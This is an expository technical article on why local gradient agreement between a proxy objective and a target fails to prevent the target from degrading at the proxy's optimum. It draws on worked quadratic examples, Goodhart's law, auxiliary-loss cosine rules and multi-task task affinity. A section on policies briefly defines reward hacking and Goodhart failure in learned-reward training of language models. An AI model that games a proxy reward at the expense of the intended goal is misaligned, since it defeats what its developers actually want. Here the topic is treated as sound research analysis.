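# Why a proxy whose gradient agrees with the target's can still fail at the proxy's optimum

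## What it means for a proxy and a target to agree to first order

A proxy is an objective that people optimise in place of another, the target, because the target is hard to measure or write down. For example, schools reward exam marks in place of understanding, and developers train chatbots on a learned score that stands in for human judgement of the answers. Different fields call the target the true reward, gold reward or main loss.

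A proxy and its target agree about small changes when a small step from the current point, in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, also raises the target. This is a weaker condition than matching everywhere. Calculus makes it precise and guarantees that a short enough step raises the target. The condition gives very little information about the point where the proxy is highest, which is where sustained optimisation leads.

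Kong and Fresca (2026) give a clean example from fluid mechanics in *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies*. They wanted to reduce the forces on a cylinder in a steady stream by rotating it in time with the vortices it sheds. Their target was a weighted sum of drag and lift (lower is better), which only a slow, accurate flow solver could compute. Their proxy was a neural network's prediction of that sum. At eight states spread over one shedding cycle, they computed the derivative of the objective with respect to the rotation through both the network and the solver. The two derivatives had the same sign at every state and a correlation of 0.996. They then optimised a controller through the network and scored it in the solver. Over three training runs, the objective was on average 0.52% worse than with no control when they took the best of eight checkpoints from each run, and 1.25% worse at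 the final checkpoints.

The effect is small and rests on only three runs, but Kong and Fresca could trace its cause. The network's derivatives were right at the states where they had measured them. Training had moved to controllers that rotate the cylinder hardest at phases of the cycle between 77° and 122°, while according to the solver's derivatives the rotation should be hardest between 124° and 163°. A much simpler rule, fitted to the network's derivatives and held to a small fixed amplitude, cut the objective by 3.83%. So the local information was good enough to build a working controller, but an optimiser without those restrictions still used the same network to build a bad one.

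### Gradients, and when two of them agree

Suppose an optimiser can adjust n numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), such as the weights of a network. The target T(x) and the proxy P(x) each assign x a single number, where higher is better. (A loss, where lower is better, can be converted by flipping its sign.) The partial derivative of T with respect to x₁ is the rate at which T changes when only x₁ changes. The gradient g_T is the list of all n partial derivatives. As an arrow at x, it points in the direction in which T increases fastest, and its length ‖g_T‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is how steeply T increases in that direction. The proxy's gradient, g_P, is defined the same way.

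The inner product ⟨g_T, g_P⟩ is what one gets by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Dividing it by both lengths gives the cosine of the angle θ between the arrows:

cos θ = ⟨g_T, g_P⟩ / (‖g_T‖ ‖g_P‖)

The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The gradients agree at a point when their inner product there is positive, or equivalently when the angle between them is less than 90°.

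This condition is easy to meet. In another of Kong and Fresca's experiments, on turbulent flow, a network failed all three accuracy tests they had set for its derivatives, but its gradient still made an acute angle with the solver's at all 20 states they sampled.

### What agreement guarantees

Start at x and move along the proxy's gradient to x + ηg_P, where η is the step size. Along this line the target is an ordinary function of one variable, f(η) = T(x + ηg_P). By the chain rule, its slope at η = 0 is the sum, over all coordinates, of the target's partial derivative times the speed at which that coordinate moves. That sum is the inner product of the two gradients, so for small η

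T(x + ηg_P) − T(x) ≈ η⟨g_T, g_P⟩.

If the gradients agree, the right-hand side is positive and a small enough step raises the target.

How small is small enough depends on how quickly the target's gradient changes from place to place. Suppose it changes at a rate of at most L: at two points a distance d apart, the target's gradients differ by an arrow no longer than Ld. After a partial step of size t the optimiser has travelled a distance t‖g_P‖, so the target's gradient has changed by at most Lt‖g_P‖. An inner product never exceeds the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so the slope of f has dropped by at most Lt‖g_P‖². Adding up these worst-case drops from t = 0 to t = η gives ½Lη²‖g_P‖², and therefore

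T(x + ηg_P) − T(x) ≥ η⟨g_T, g_P⟩ − ½Lη²‖g_P‖².

The gain grows in proportion to η and the possible damage in proportion to η². The gain wins, and improvement is certain, as long as

0 < η < 2⟨g_T, g_P⟩ / (L‖g_P‖²).

Kong and Fresca state this bound for a single control action. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) derives the same bound for a language model's success rate during training. Kong and Fresca also calculate how much an imperfect angle reduces the guaranteed gain. The largest gain the inequality guarantees is ‖g_T‖² cos²θ / (2L), reached at half the maximum step. This is cos²θ times the largest gain guaranteed for a step along the target's own gradient, so a cosine of 0.7 keeps about half of it.

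A small example shows the bound at work. Let the optimiser control two numbers, u and v, both starting at zero, with

T = 3u + 4v − ½(u² + v²) and P = u.

At the start g_T = (3, 4) and g_P = (1, 0). The inner product is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3, the lengths are 5 and 1, and the cosine is 0.6. The target's gradient at any point is (3 − u, 4 − v), which changes at a rate of 1, so L = 1 and the bound is 2 × 3 / (1 × 1) = 6. A step of size 1 raises the target by 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. A step of size 3 raises it by 4.5, the most possible in this direction. A step of size 6 brings it back to its starting value, and any longer step leaves it below that value. Because this example reaches the bound exactly, improving the bound would require assuming more about the target.

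The bound shows that a safe step exists, but in practice it doesn't show how long that step can be, because L is usually unknown. Kong and Fresca do not estimate it. An optimiser also takes many steps, and the guarantee applies to each new step only if the gradients still agree at the new point. In the example, the inner product after a total move of η is 3 − η, which reaches zero at η = 3 and is negative beyond that. A constraint can also invalidate the guarantee by turning the path away from the proxy's gradient.

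In *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) use the cosine between gradients to decide when a helper loss should influence the training of a main one, but they warn that it is a local quantity and cannot support global conclusions. A negative cosine at one step does not prove that the helper loss will do harm over a whole run, nor does a positive one prove that it will help. Kong and Fresca found the more worrying problem, local agreement that does not hold elsewhere, again when a network whose derivatives passed their tests around one fixed action failed them around the actions that the finished controller took.

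### Three ways to fail at the proxy's optimum

The proxy optimum is the point where the proxy is as high as the constraints allow. People who say that a proxy "failed" there may mean that the target ended below its starting value, below its best value along the path, or below the best value the constraints permit. Each of these implies the next. In the second case, stopping earlier would have been better, even if the target ended above its start. The third can happen even if the target rose along the whole path.

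The same example produces all three. If the optimiser can move at most a distance r from the start, the proxy optimum is the point (r, 0), since P = u. The straight path to that point follows the proxy's gradient.

| Distance allowed, r | Target at the proxy optimum | Best target on the path | Best target within the distance | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | below attainable best only |
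| 4 | 4 | 4.5 | 12 | also below best on the path |
| 8 | −8 | 4.5 | 12.5 | also below the starting value of 0 |

The gradients at the start are identical in all three rows, so the initial cosine of 0.6 doesn't determine which failure occurs. The target's final value isn't enough to distinguish the failures either, because it is 4 in both of the first two rows. Only tracking the target along the way would show that it had already begun to fall in the second row.

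The cylinder fits the scheme, with one qualification. Its controllers ended below their best checkpoint and far below the 3.83% that the simple rule achieved. They also ended below "no control", but that is an external baseline and may differ from the training runs' starting value.

### Policies, visit counts, correlation and KL divergence

In much of the research on proxies, the optimiser adjusts a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state or, for a language model, of each output for each input. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. The policy's expected reward is the total reward it receives on average, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is usually a little below 1.

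*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy by its visit counts (or occupancy measure), the average discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. If γ = 0.9 and the policy takes an action in the same state at steps 0 and 2, the count for that action in that state is 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. The expected reward is the sum of each visit count times the matching reward, so it is linear in the visit counts, and its gradient with respect to them is the list of rewards, which is the same at every policy.

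Correlation is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means, divided by the product of their standard deviations. It ranges from −1 to 1, and its value depends on which cases one averages over. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) averages over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Optimisation starts from this policy, and somebody judged the proxy to be reasonable under it.

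For policies, the correlation between proxy and target rewards is closely related to gradient agreement. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) treat one small training step as changing each output's probability in proportion to how far its proxy reward is above or below average. The expected target reward then changes by η times the covariance of the two rewards. Covariance has the same sign as correlation, so a positive correlation under the current policy means that the first step raises the expected target reward. This is an approximation, because real training changes weights that all outputs share. When Ye and Benton trained models to write short stories and research plans, a positive correlation led to gains "sometimes but not always", and the correlation shrank as training went on.

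A sensible-looking proxy can fail even this first test. Xu and colleagues construct a student model that picks route A with probability 0.2 and route B with probability 0.8. It completes A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.8, so its success rate is 0.66. Its teacher picks route A with probability 0.8 and has a success rate of 0.94, since it can finish either route. If the proxy is closeness to the teacher's choice of route, its covariance with the student's success is negative. The student's success rate therefore falls from the first step, and it reaches 0.24 when the student's route probabilities match the teacher's.

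The correlation also has to hold across the variables the optimiser can change. For a cluster of three cylinders, Kong and Fresca trained a network whose predictions of the objective correlated with the true values at 0.9996. But its derivatives with respect to the cylinders' rotations correlated with the solver's at only 0.459. A control rule built on those derivatives made the objective 18.04% worse, while the same kind of rule built on a network with accurate derivatives improved it by 16.04%.

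Optimisation pressure means how far somebody has optimised the proxy: the number of steps, the strictness of selection, or the distance from the reference policy. The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a trained policy π and a reference policy π₀, it is the average of log(π/π₀) over outputs drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies coincide and grows as π favours outputs that π₀ rarely produces. The KL divergence between the student's and the teacher's choice of route is 0.6 × log 4, or about 0.83. Developers who train language models on learned rewards commonly subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the reference policy.

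The senses of failure have exact counterparts in the literature. Karwowski and colleagues scale the target so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, then subtract its highest value at any optimisation pressure from its value at full pressure. A negative result means that the target ended below its highest value on the path. Laidlaw and colleagues use the term "reward hacking" only when optimising a proxy that had correlated with the target produces a policy that scores below the reference policy on the target. In their view, a mediocre result need not count.

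Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, classify outcomes by what happens to the target's average as selection on the proxy becomes stricter. In the strong case the average falls to the lowest value the target can take, and in the weak case it stays below the highest. In the benign case the average reaches the target's maximum even though the correlation between proxy and target among the selected items falls to zero, so a vanishing correlation does not by itself indicate harm.

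### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

The name in that title comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later rewording that Majka and El-Mhamdi credit to Keith Hoskin, with Marilyn Strathern as its populariser. (The word "target" in it refers to the proxy.)

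Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four kinds of failure, following a list Garrabrant drew up in 2017. Regressional Goodhart is the shortfall that occurs because selecting for a high proxy also selects for high error in the proxy. Extremal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and target are related differently at extreme values than in the range where people observed them. Causal Goodhart occurs when somebody intervenes on the proxy by a route that does not pass through the target, as when a teacher simply changes the marks. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when an agent with different aims exploits the choice of proxy, as in the perhaps legendary story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

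Regressional and extremal Goodhart are the two kinds at issue when an optimiser pushes up a fixed proxy that nobody is gaming, because selection pressure alone is enough to produce them. Extremal Goodhart tends to do more damage. It can push the target below where it started, whereas regressional Goodhart with well-behaved errors leaves the target rising, though by less than the proxy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between them to that between interpolation and extrapolation. A proxy headed for extremal failure may show no sign of breaking under weak optimisation, so checking the gradients near the starting point may not reveal the problem.

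## Two quadratic losses: agreement at the start, conflict near the proxy's optimum

Gradients that agree at the start of a run can conflict later, even when the optimiser adjusts only one number. Du and colleagues introduce their method with a main loss of (θ − 10)², which is the target here, and an auxiliary loss of θ², which is the proxy. Lower is better for both, so the optimiser moves against the gradient, but the test for agreement is the same as before. The target is lowest at θ = 10 and the proxy at θ = 0.

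The gradients are 2(θ − 10) and 2θ. In one dimension they point either the same way or opposite ways, so their cosine is 1 or −1. At θ = −20 the gradients are −60 and −40, and the cosine is 1. At θ = 5 they are −10 and 10, and the cosine is −1. The gradients agree when θ is below 0 or above 10, and conflict in between.

### One endpoint, two starting points

Suppose the optimiser starts at θ = 15 and descends the proxy. The target loss is 25, the target and proxy gradients are 10 and 30, and their cosine is 1. The target loss falls to 0 as θ falls to 10, then rises towards 100 as θ approaches 0. With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies θ by 0.8, so the first two steps take θ to 12 and then 9.6, where the target loss is 0.16. After ten steps, θ is about 1.6 and the target loss is about 70. Smaller steps would not help, because the optimiser would still converge to θ = 0, only more slowly.

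If the run starts at θ = −20, the target loss falls from 900 to 100, and the gradients agree at every point on the way. But the run stops 10 units short of the target's minimum, because the proxy's gradient shrinks to zero at θ = 0, where the target's gradient is still −20. Monitoring the cosine would give no warning of this, because the cosine stays at 1 however short the proxy's gradient becomes.

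Both runs approach the same point, where the target loss is 100. The run from 15 fails in all three senses, since it ends worse than it started. The run from −20 fails only in the weakest sense, because it falls short of the best attainable point. If "failure" meant ending with a higher target loss than at the start, the same proxy optimum would count as a failure or a success depending on which side the run started from.

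### A steep direction can dominate the cosine

With two parameters, the cosine between the gradients can take values between −1 and 1, and a high value can be misleading. Let the proxy loss be ½(x² + 10y²) and the target loss ½((x − 5)² + 10y²). Both losses are lowest at y = 0, but the proxy's minimum is at x = 0 and the target's is at x = 5. Both curve ten times as sharply in y as in x.

At the point (6, 1) the proxy's gradient is (6, 10) and the target's is (1, 10). Their inner product is 6 + 100 = 106 and their cosine is about 0.90. Gradient flow on the proxy from this point, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become very small, gives x = 6e⁻ᵗ and y = e⁻¹⁰ᵗ at time t.

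| Time | Point (x, y) | Cosine | Proxy loss | Target loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (6, 1) | 0.90 | 23 | 5.5 |
| 0.1 | (5.43, 0.37) | 0.65 | 15.4 | 0.77 |
| 0.23 | (4.77, 0.10) | −0.02 | 11.4 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | (3.64, 0.01) | −1.00 | 6.6 | 0.93 |
| 1 | (2.21, 0.00) | −1.00 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| Limit | (0, 0) | undefined | 0 | 12.5 |

The target loss reaches its minimum, about 0.08, when the proxy loss has fallen only half as far as it eventually will. As the proxy loss falls the rest of the way, the target loss rises to 12.5, more than twice its starting value.

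The steep y direction contributes 100 of the initial inner product of 106. The optimiser also finishes first in this direction, since y shrinks ten times as fast as x in relative terms. The early cosine therefore mostly reflects agreement along y, and once y has converged, the optimiser is left with the slow x direction, where the two losses disagree.

Moving the start to (4, 1) makes this clearer. The target loss there is also 5.5, but x is already below 5, so reducing it further increases the target loss. The proxy's gradient is (4, 10) and the target's is (−1, 10), which gives a cosine of 0.89. The cosine therefore barely distinguishes a start where the losses already conflict in x from one where they agree in both directions.

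### Why the last of the proxy's improvement is so expensive

Neither example depends on specially chosen numbers. Any smooth proxy loss has zero gradient at an interior minimum, meaning a minimum from which the optimiser could move in every direction. If the gradient weren't zero, a small step against it would lower the proxy loss further. The target's gradient, g_T, need not be zero at the same point.

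Suppose we move a small distance ε from the proxy optimum, directly against the target's gradient g_T. The proxy's gradient is zero at its optimum, so its loss rises by only about ½cε², where c is its curvature in that direction. The target's gradient is nonzero there, so its loss falls by about ε‖g_T‖. The ratio of the target's decrease to the proxy's increase is therefore about 2‖g_T‖/(cε), which grows without limit as ε shrinks.

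In the one-dimensional example, moving from θ = 0 to θ = 0.1 raises the proxy loss by 0.01 and lowers the target loss from 100 to 98.01, a decrease 199 times as large as the proxy's increase. Moving only to θ = 0.01 raises the proxy loss by 0.0001 and lowers the target loss by 0.1999, a ratio of 1,999. An optimiser that moves in the other direction, from θ = 0.01 to θ = 0, therefore raises the target loss by 1,999 units for each unit it takes off the proxy loss.

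The gain shrinks along with ε, so stopping very close to the proxy optimum sacrifices almost none of the proxy's improvement but barely reduces the target loss. Stopping much earlier can reduce the target loss substantially and still keep most of the proxy's improvement. For example, stopping at θ = 2.93 halves the target loss, from 100 at the proxy optimum to 50, and leaves a proxy loss of 8.6. The run from 15 began with a proxy loss of 225, so it gives up less than 4% of the proxy's improvement.

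Researchers who study optimisation with several objectives call a point efficient, or Pareto optimal, if no change improves one objective without worsening another. Here the efficient points are those from θ = 0 to θ = 10. Arthur Geoffrion's stricter notion of proper efficiency, as *Improperly Efficient Solutions in a Class of Vector Optimization Problems* (2020) describes it, also requires a constant that bounds the ratio of the gain in one objective to the loss in another. Of these points, only the two endpoints, where one of the losses is at its minimum, fail that condition.

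*Towards multiobjective optimization and control of smart grids* (2019) reports the same pattern in a problem with two weighted objectives. Every efficient point is properly efficient except those found by putting all the weight on a single objective. At a weight of 0.2, improving one objective by one unit worsens the other by at most about 4.74 units. In the quadratic example, giving the target a weight of only 0.2 and the proxy 0.8 moves the optimum to θ = 2, where the exchange rate is 4 instead of unlimited, as it is at the proxy's optimum.

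*Non-Extreme Individual Minima for Improved Pareto Front Sampling Efficiency and Decision-Making* (2026) turns this into a rule that caps the exchange rate and replaces an objective's minimum with the best point within the cap. With a cap of 9, the quadratic example would stop at θ = 1. Both repairs require evaluating the target, and the difficulty of doing so is often why a proxy was needed.

Efficiency also helps explain why agreement tends to come before conflict. While the gradients agree, a single step can improve both losses. Once the optimiser has used up those joint improvements, it can improve one loss only by worsening the other. In the two-dimensional example, the efficient points lie on the segment from (0, 0) to (5, 0), and the cosine reaches −1.00 as the path settles onto it. The essay *Constructing Goodhart* argues that if people make easy improvements all the time, they should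 expect to be at an efficient point already when they start pushing a proxy, and will then certainly harm some other objective. Its example is a factory judged by how many nails it makes. If the true goal is a balance between quantity and quality, and perfectionism has kept output too low, making more nails helps until output passes the best balance, and then does harm.

### When the target is flat at the same point

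The argument fails if the target's gradient is also zero at the proxy optimum. Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella (2026) study such a case in *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning*. They train a student network on noisy labels from a fixed teacher network that has a main output and an auxiliary one. The teacher's weights minimise both losses, so adding the auxiliary loss to the main one does not move the minimum and changes only how widely the student's weights fluctuate around it.

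For linear networks, Milanesio and colleagues give the main loss a weight of 1 and the auxiliary loss a weight of β, and find that the auxiliary loss multiplies the main task's remaining error by

1 − ρ²β(1 − β)/(1 + β),

where ρ is the correlation between the tasks. The best weight is √2 − 1, or about 0.41, whatever the correlation. It cuts the error by 17% when the tasks coincide. A weight above 1 makes the error larger than with no auxiliary loss at all. So a shared minimum does not make every weight harmless, but the damage is of a milder sort. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to the learning rate, whereas the loss of 100 in the quadratic example persists however small the steps are.

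The target loss can be high at the proxy's optimum even if the target's gradient is zero there. Suppose the proxy is still θ², but the target loss is (θ² − 4)². At θ = 2.5 the gradients agree and the target loss is about 5. Descending the proxy lowers the target loss to 0 at θ = 2, then raises it to 16 at θ = 0, where the target loss has a local maximum and its gradient is therefore zero.

### Agreement depends on the units

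Suppose again that higher is better, and that the proxy's gradient is (1, 1) and the target's is (1, −0.5). Their inner product is 0.5, so they agree. If the second coordinate is a length in feet, we could equally well record it in yards. Moving one yard has three times the effect of moving one foot, so the gradients become (1, 3) and (1, −1.5). Their inner product is now 1 − 4.5 = −3.5, so they conflict.

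Changing the units changes the gradient step but not the two objectives. When the second coordinate is measured in feet, following the proxy's gradient moves it one foot for each unit of movement in the first coordinate. When it is measured in yards, following the gradient moves it three yards, or nine feet, for each unit, and that much movement hurts the target. Both calculations are correct because they describe different steps.

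Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2018), in *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function*, trace the problem to the steepest direction, which has no meaning until we choose how to measure distance. They compare it to a mountaineer who climbs at right angles to the contour lines on a map. A sheared map of the same mountain would lead the mountaineer up a different route. Dividing each variable by its mean or maximum removes the units, but Surace and colleagues point out that this only replaces one arbitrary choice with another.

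Rescaling the axes can flip the sign of the cosine only if the gradients agree along some axes and conflict along others. It therefore can't flip the sign in the one-dimensional example or at the start, (6, 1), where the gradients agree along both axes. It also doesn't affect the ε argument, because a zero gradient is zero in any units. At (4, 1), however, measuring x in units more than five times as large turns the cosine of 0.89 negative.

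Neural networks have no natural units for their weights. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows how this affects gradients in transformers, the networks behind most language models. Each attention head in a transformer multiplies two sets of weights together, so doubling the first set and halving the second leaves every output unchanged but halves the first set's gradient and doubles the second's. Kim applied such rescalings in 66 tests on trained text classifiers and ranked the heads by gradient size before and after. In the median test, only one of the three top-ranked heads stayed in the top three, although the predictions were identical. The same rescaling can also reverse the sign of the inner product between two losses' gradients when one set of weights contributes positively to it and the other negatively, though Kim compared gradient sizes and rankings, not cosines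 between two losses' gradients.

The choice of optimiser also matters, because many optimisers do not step along the gradient. Adam rescales each coordinate by the recent size of its gradients, and momentum methods mix in gradients from earlier points. *Gradient-Update Mismatch* (2026) measures the effect in networks that learn to solve differential equations, where one loss covers the equation and others cover the boundary and initial conditions. At each step, the experiment gave the optimiser a direction that conflicted with none of the losses. The resulting update never conflicted with any loss under plain gradient descent, but it did in 51.3% to 86.3% of steps with momentum and 12.8% to 64.6% with Adam, depending on the problem. Correcting the update after the optimiser had computed it removed these conflicts and reduced the solution error in every setting.

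The better test is to multiply each of the target's partial derivatives by the distance the optimiser will move in that coordinate, and add up the results. Switching from feet to yards triples the derivative and divides the distance by three, so the sum stays the same. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) comes closer to this test by comparing the gradients from generic text and from a Wikipedia-based target after applying Adam's rescaling to both.

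### Rechecking the cosine at every step

Since agreement is local, Du and colleagues recheck it at each training step by computing the main and auxiliary gradients. If the cosine between them is zero or positive, the algorithm moves along their sum, and if it is negative, the algorithm uses only the main gradient. A second version multiplies the auxiliary gradient by the cosine, or by zero when the cosine is negative.

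With a step size of 0.1, the optimiser starts at θ = 15, where the combined gradient is 40, and moves to 11. The next step takes it to 8.6, past the target's minimum at 10. The gradients now conflict, so the algorithm drops the proxy's gradient and uses only the target's, which moves θ back up to 8.88 and eventually to 10. After three steps the target loss is 1.25, compared with 6.55 if the optimiser had used only the target's gradient from the start. The proxy therefore speeds up the early steps but doesn't change where the run converges.

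Du and colleagues prove that this holds generally. The inner product of their combined step with the main gradient is the squared length of the main gradient plus a nonnegative term. This inner product can be zero only where the main gradient is zero, so with small enough steps the method converges to a stationary point of the main loss. The result holds for any auxiliary direction, even one that is not the gradient of any loss.

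The proof does not cover the speed of convergence. Du and colleagues construct a main loss with a nearly flat region and an auxiliary loss whose minimum lies inside it. The main loss falls all the way to that minimum, so the cosine check does not exclude the auxiliary gradient, but progress then slows badly because the main gradient is tiny. Guarantees of faster learning need stronger assumptions. *ConceptM³oE* (2026), a paper on pathology image analysis, proves that auxiliary losses can speed up convergence, but it has to assume that the gradients stay aligned throughout training.

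The rule can also take effect late. In one experiment, Du and colleagues trained an image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with one class of object to recognise as the main task and another as the auxiliary task. For unrelated pairs, such as traffic lights and rock pythons, the cosine was mostly negative, and training on both tasks with equal weight was less accurate than training on the main task alone. The cosine rule blocked the harmful transfer and recovered the lost accuracy only after about 15,000 steps. Du and colleagues suggest that noise was partly responsible, since each gradient comes from a small batch of images, which makes the estimated cosine unreliable.

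Du and colleagues tested the cosine rule in a reinforcement learning experiment. They trained a teacher to collect rewards of 5 and 10 points in small grid worlds, then removed the 10-point rewards and trained a student in the altered worlds. Imitating the teacher helped the student at first but misled it later. Averaged over 1,000 pairs of worlds, final scores were 0 points for students that only imitated, about 1 for students that learned only from reward or from an unweighted sum of both signals, and about 3 for students that used the cosine rule. But when Du and colleagues left the 10-point rewards in place, so that the teacher was right everywhere, the unweighted sum did better than the cosine rule, because noise made the rule discard good advice.

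Averaging the cosine over time reduces the noise but slows the response. For the Atari game Breakout, Du and colleagues used a running average that gave each new measurement a weight of 0.001, so it took on the order of a thousand steps to register a change. Blocking every conflict may also be too strict, because allowing a temporary rise in the main loss can help a network leave a poor region. Du and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not see it in their experiments.

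More recent methods keep part of the conflicting gradient instead of discarding it. *CORD* (2026), which trains language-model agents on both task rewards and a teacher's guidance, protects one gradient and changes the other as little as possible. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) uses a loss to correct where a robot's model directs its attention, and removes only the conflicting component of that loss's gradient. It did so in 11,152 of 20,000 training steps, so checking for conflict only at the start would have been of little use. The order in the quadratic examples, agreement first and conflict later, is common but not universal. In the robotics case, conflict was strongest early in training, and the cosine between the gradients later settled near zero.

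All these methods need the target's gradient, or a usable estimate of it, at every step. Anyone who has that can descend the target directly, and the benefit of the proxy is then speed or better-learned features. The check is unavailable when differentiating the target takes too much computation. Xu and colleagues use the gradient of the success rate only to analyse their method for training a language model on a teacher's preferences. In training, they use a signal that is easier to compute, whether each sampled answer is correct, and strengthen the teacher's corrections that match it. That signal carries information about the target, but using it does not provide the guarantee that Du and colleagues proved.

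## Multi-task learning: what gradient agreement during training predicts about the trained model

Du and colleagues use a cosine rule to decide at each training step whether a helper task may influence a main one. The rule doesn't establish whether the helper improves the finished network, which researchers in multi-task learning have tested directly. They train one network on several tasks at once, such as estimating depth and finding edges in the same photograph. The tasks share most of the weights, and each has a small set of its own that turns the shared part's output into an answer.

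Any of the tasks can serve as the target. The target's gain is the relative reduction in its test loss when a network learns it alongside other tasks instead of alone. A negative gain, called negative transfer, means that joint training made the target's test loss higher. Testing every combination of n tasks would require training 2ⁿ − 1 networks, so a measurement from a single run that predicted the gains would save a lot of computation.

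### Inter-task affinity

Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed such a measurement. They train all the tasks together. At step t they move the shared weights by one gradient step on task i alone, record what happens to task j's loss on the same batch of data, and then put the weights back. The inter-task affinity of i on j at that step is

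Zᵢ→ⱼ(t) = 1 − Lⱼ(after the step on i) / Lⱼ(before the step on i).

An affinity of 0.02 means the step on task i cut task j's loss by 2%. Fifty and colleagues average these affinities over training, choose the groups of tasks with the highest total affinity, and train a separate network for each group.

For a small step size η, the affinity from task i to task j is approximately η⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩ / Lⱼ, so it is positive when the gradients agree. Unlike the cosine, it depends on the lengths of the gradients, and dividing by Lⱼ makes it differ from the affinity from j to i. The measured affinity also reflects some curvature, because the step is finite.

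The one-dimensional losses show why averaging helps. Let task j be the target, with loss (θ − 10)², and task i the proxy, with loss θ². Start at θ = 15 and train on the sum of the two with a step size of 0.1. A step on i alone would take θ to 12 and the target loss from 25 to 4, an affinity of 0.84. The joint step takes θ to 11. The gradients still agree there, but a step on i alone would overshoot the target's minimum and raise the target loss from 1 to 1.44, an affinity of −0.44. Over the first ten steps the average affinity is −0.82. Unlike the first measurement, the average has the correct sign, because joint training settles at θ = 5 with a target loss of 25, while training on the target alone would bring that loss to 0.

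The average is still made of local measurements, so it depends on which values of θ the run passes through and for how long. If the same run starts at θ = −20, the average affinity is positive after seven steps and negative after eight, although the run is heading for θ = 5 throughout.

The average affinity also measures something different from a gain. To first order, the affinities of all the tasks on j, including j's own, add up to the fraction by which changes in the shared weights reduce j's loss at that step. Their averages over a run attribute the fall in j's loss during that run to the individual tasks. A gain compares that run with a different one, trained without task i, in which the weights followed another path.

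Even for a single step, the task with higher affinity can be the worse training partner. Fifty and colleagues construct a quadratic loss for task a that starts at 7. A step on task b lowers it to 6.96 and a step on task c only to 6.98, so b has the higher affinity. But a joint step on a and c lowers the loss to 6.07, slightly below the 6.09 from a joint step on a and b. Task b helps mainly in a steep direction that a's own gradient already covers, so part of its help is redundant. Fifty and colleagues prove that higher affinity does imply a better joint step when the loss is convex, the gradients are equally long, and the curvature and angles meet a further condition.

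### The groups that affinity chose

Fifty and colleagues tested their method on five tasks from Taskonomy, a large set of indoor images. Training the tasks in the groups it chose gave a total test loss 10.0% lower than training a single network on all five, but only 1.5% lower than training five separate networks. Groups based on the average cosine did equally well.

On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, each of the nine tasks was to recognise one facial attribute. Training on all nine together gave error rates that summed to 50.00 percentage points. Splitting the tasks by affinity into two, three or four groups reduced this to 49.66, 49.52 and 49.49, while the best possible groups gave 49.37, 48.92 and 48.57. Grouping by affinity therefore achieved about half of the possible improvement with two groups and about a third with four. It was also 22 times faster than an earlier method that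 chose groups from the measured performance of task pairs.

In another test, Fifty and colleagues used affinity to pick one partner for each attribute. Across the nine attributes, the chosen partner's improvement over a random one correlated at 0.93 with the improvement from the best partner. One attribute improved by 8.38%, while the best partner for any other gave less than 3%. Leaving that attribute out of the published figures reduces the correlation to about 0.63. Affinity picked the best partner for two attributes and the worst for one.

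### Comparisons with the final gains

In *It's a Match!* (2023), Azorin, Gallo and colleagues trained a network on each of the ten pairs of the same five Taskonomy tasks. The cosine between the two tasks' gradients, averaged over training, was positive for every pair, ranging from about 0.004 to 0.084. Yet 12 of the 20 gains, one for each task in a pair, were negative. Across all 20, the gain correlated at −0.08 with the average cosine and −0.02 with a version of affinity.

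*PiKE* (2025) found that conflict is also rare in the training of large language models, where the gradients of different tasks are mostly aligned or nearly perpendicular. In such cases, the sign of the cosine does little to distinguish helpful partner tasks from harmful ones.

Azorin and colleagues also found that the size of the cosine did not reliably predict the gain from training tasks together. Edge detection had its highest cosine with keypoint detection, but training with that task made it 9% worse. The best partner, estimating the orientation of surfaces, made it 78% better. Fifty and colleagues had found good groups among these five tasks, but grouping needs only a rough ranking, and gains also depend on the details of training. On CelebA, doubling the learning rate changed which groups were best.

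Ayman, Mukhopadhyay and Laszka (2026), in *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning*, compared affinity with gain on four datasets and found correlations of 0.10 to 0.43. They point out that affinities and gains are on different scales, and that averaging pairwise affinities ignores more complicated interactions within a group. To address both problems, they train a few groups in full, fit a curve from affinity to the measured gains, and add a correction for each task in the group. With ten fully trained groups, their predictions for new groups had correlations of 0.45 to 0.84 with the true gains, compared with 0.05 to 0.47 for the original affinities.

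A difference in scale can't explain this improvement, because multiplying every affinity by the same positive number doesn't change the correlation. Ayman and colleagues also use a revised affinity score, which correlates somewhat better with the gains of pairs (0.32 to 0.47). The curve and the correction both use results from finished training, so the full method's success is not evidence that gradients alone predict those results.

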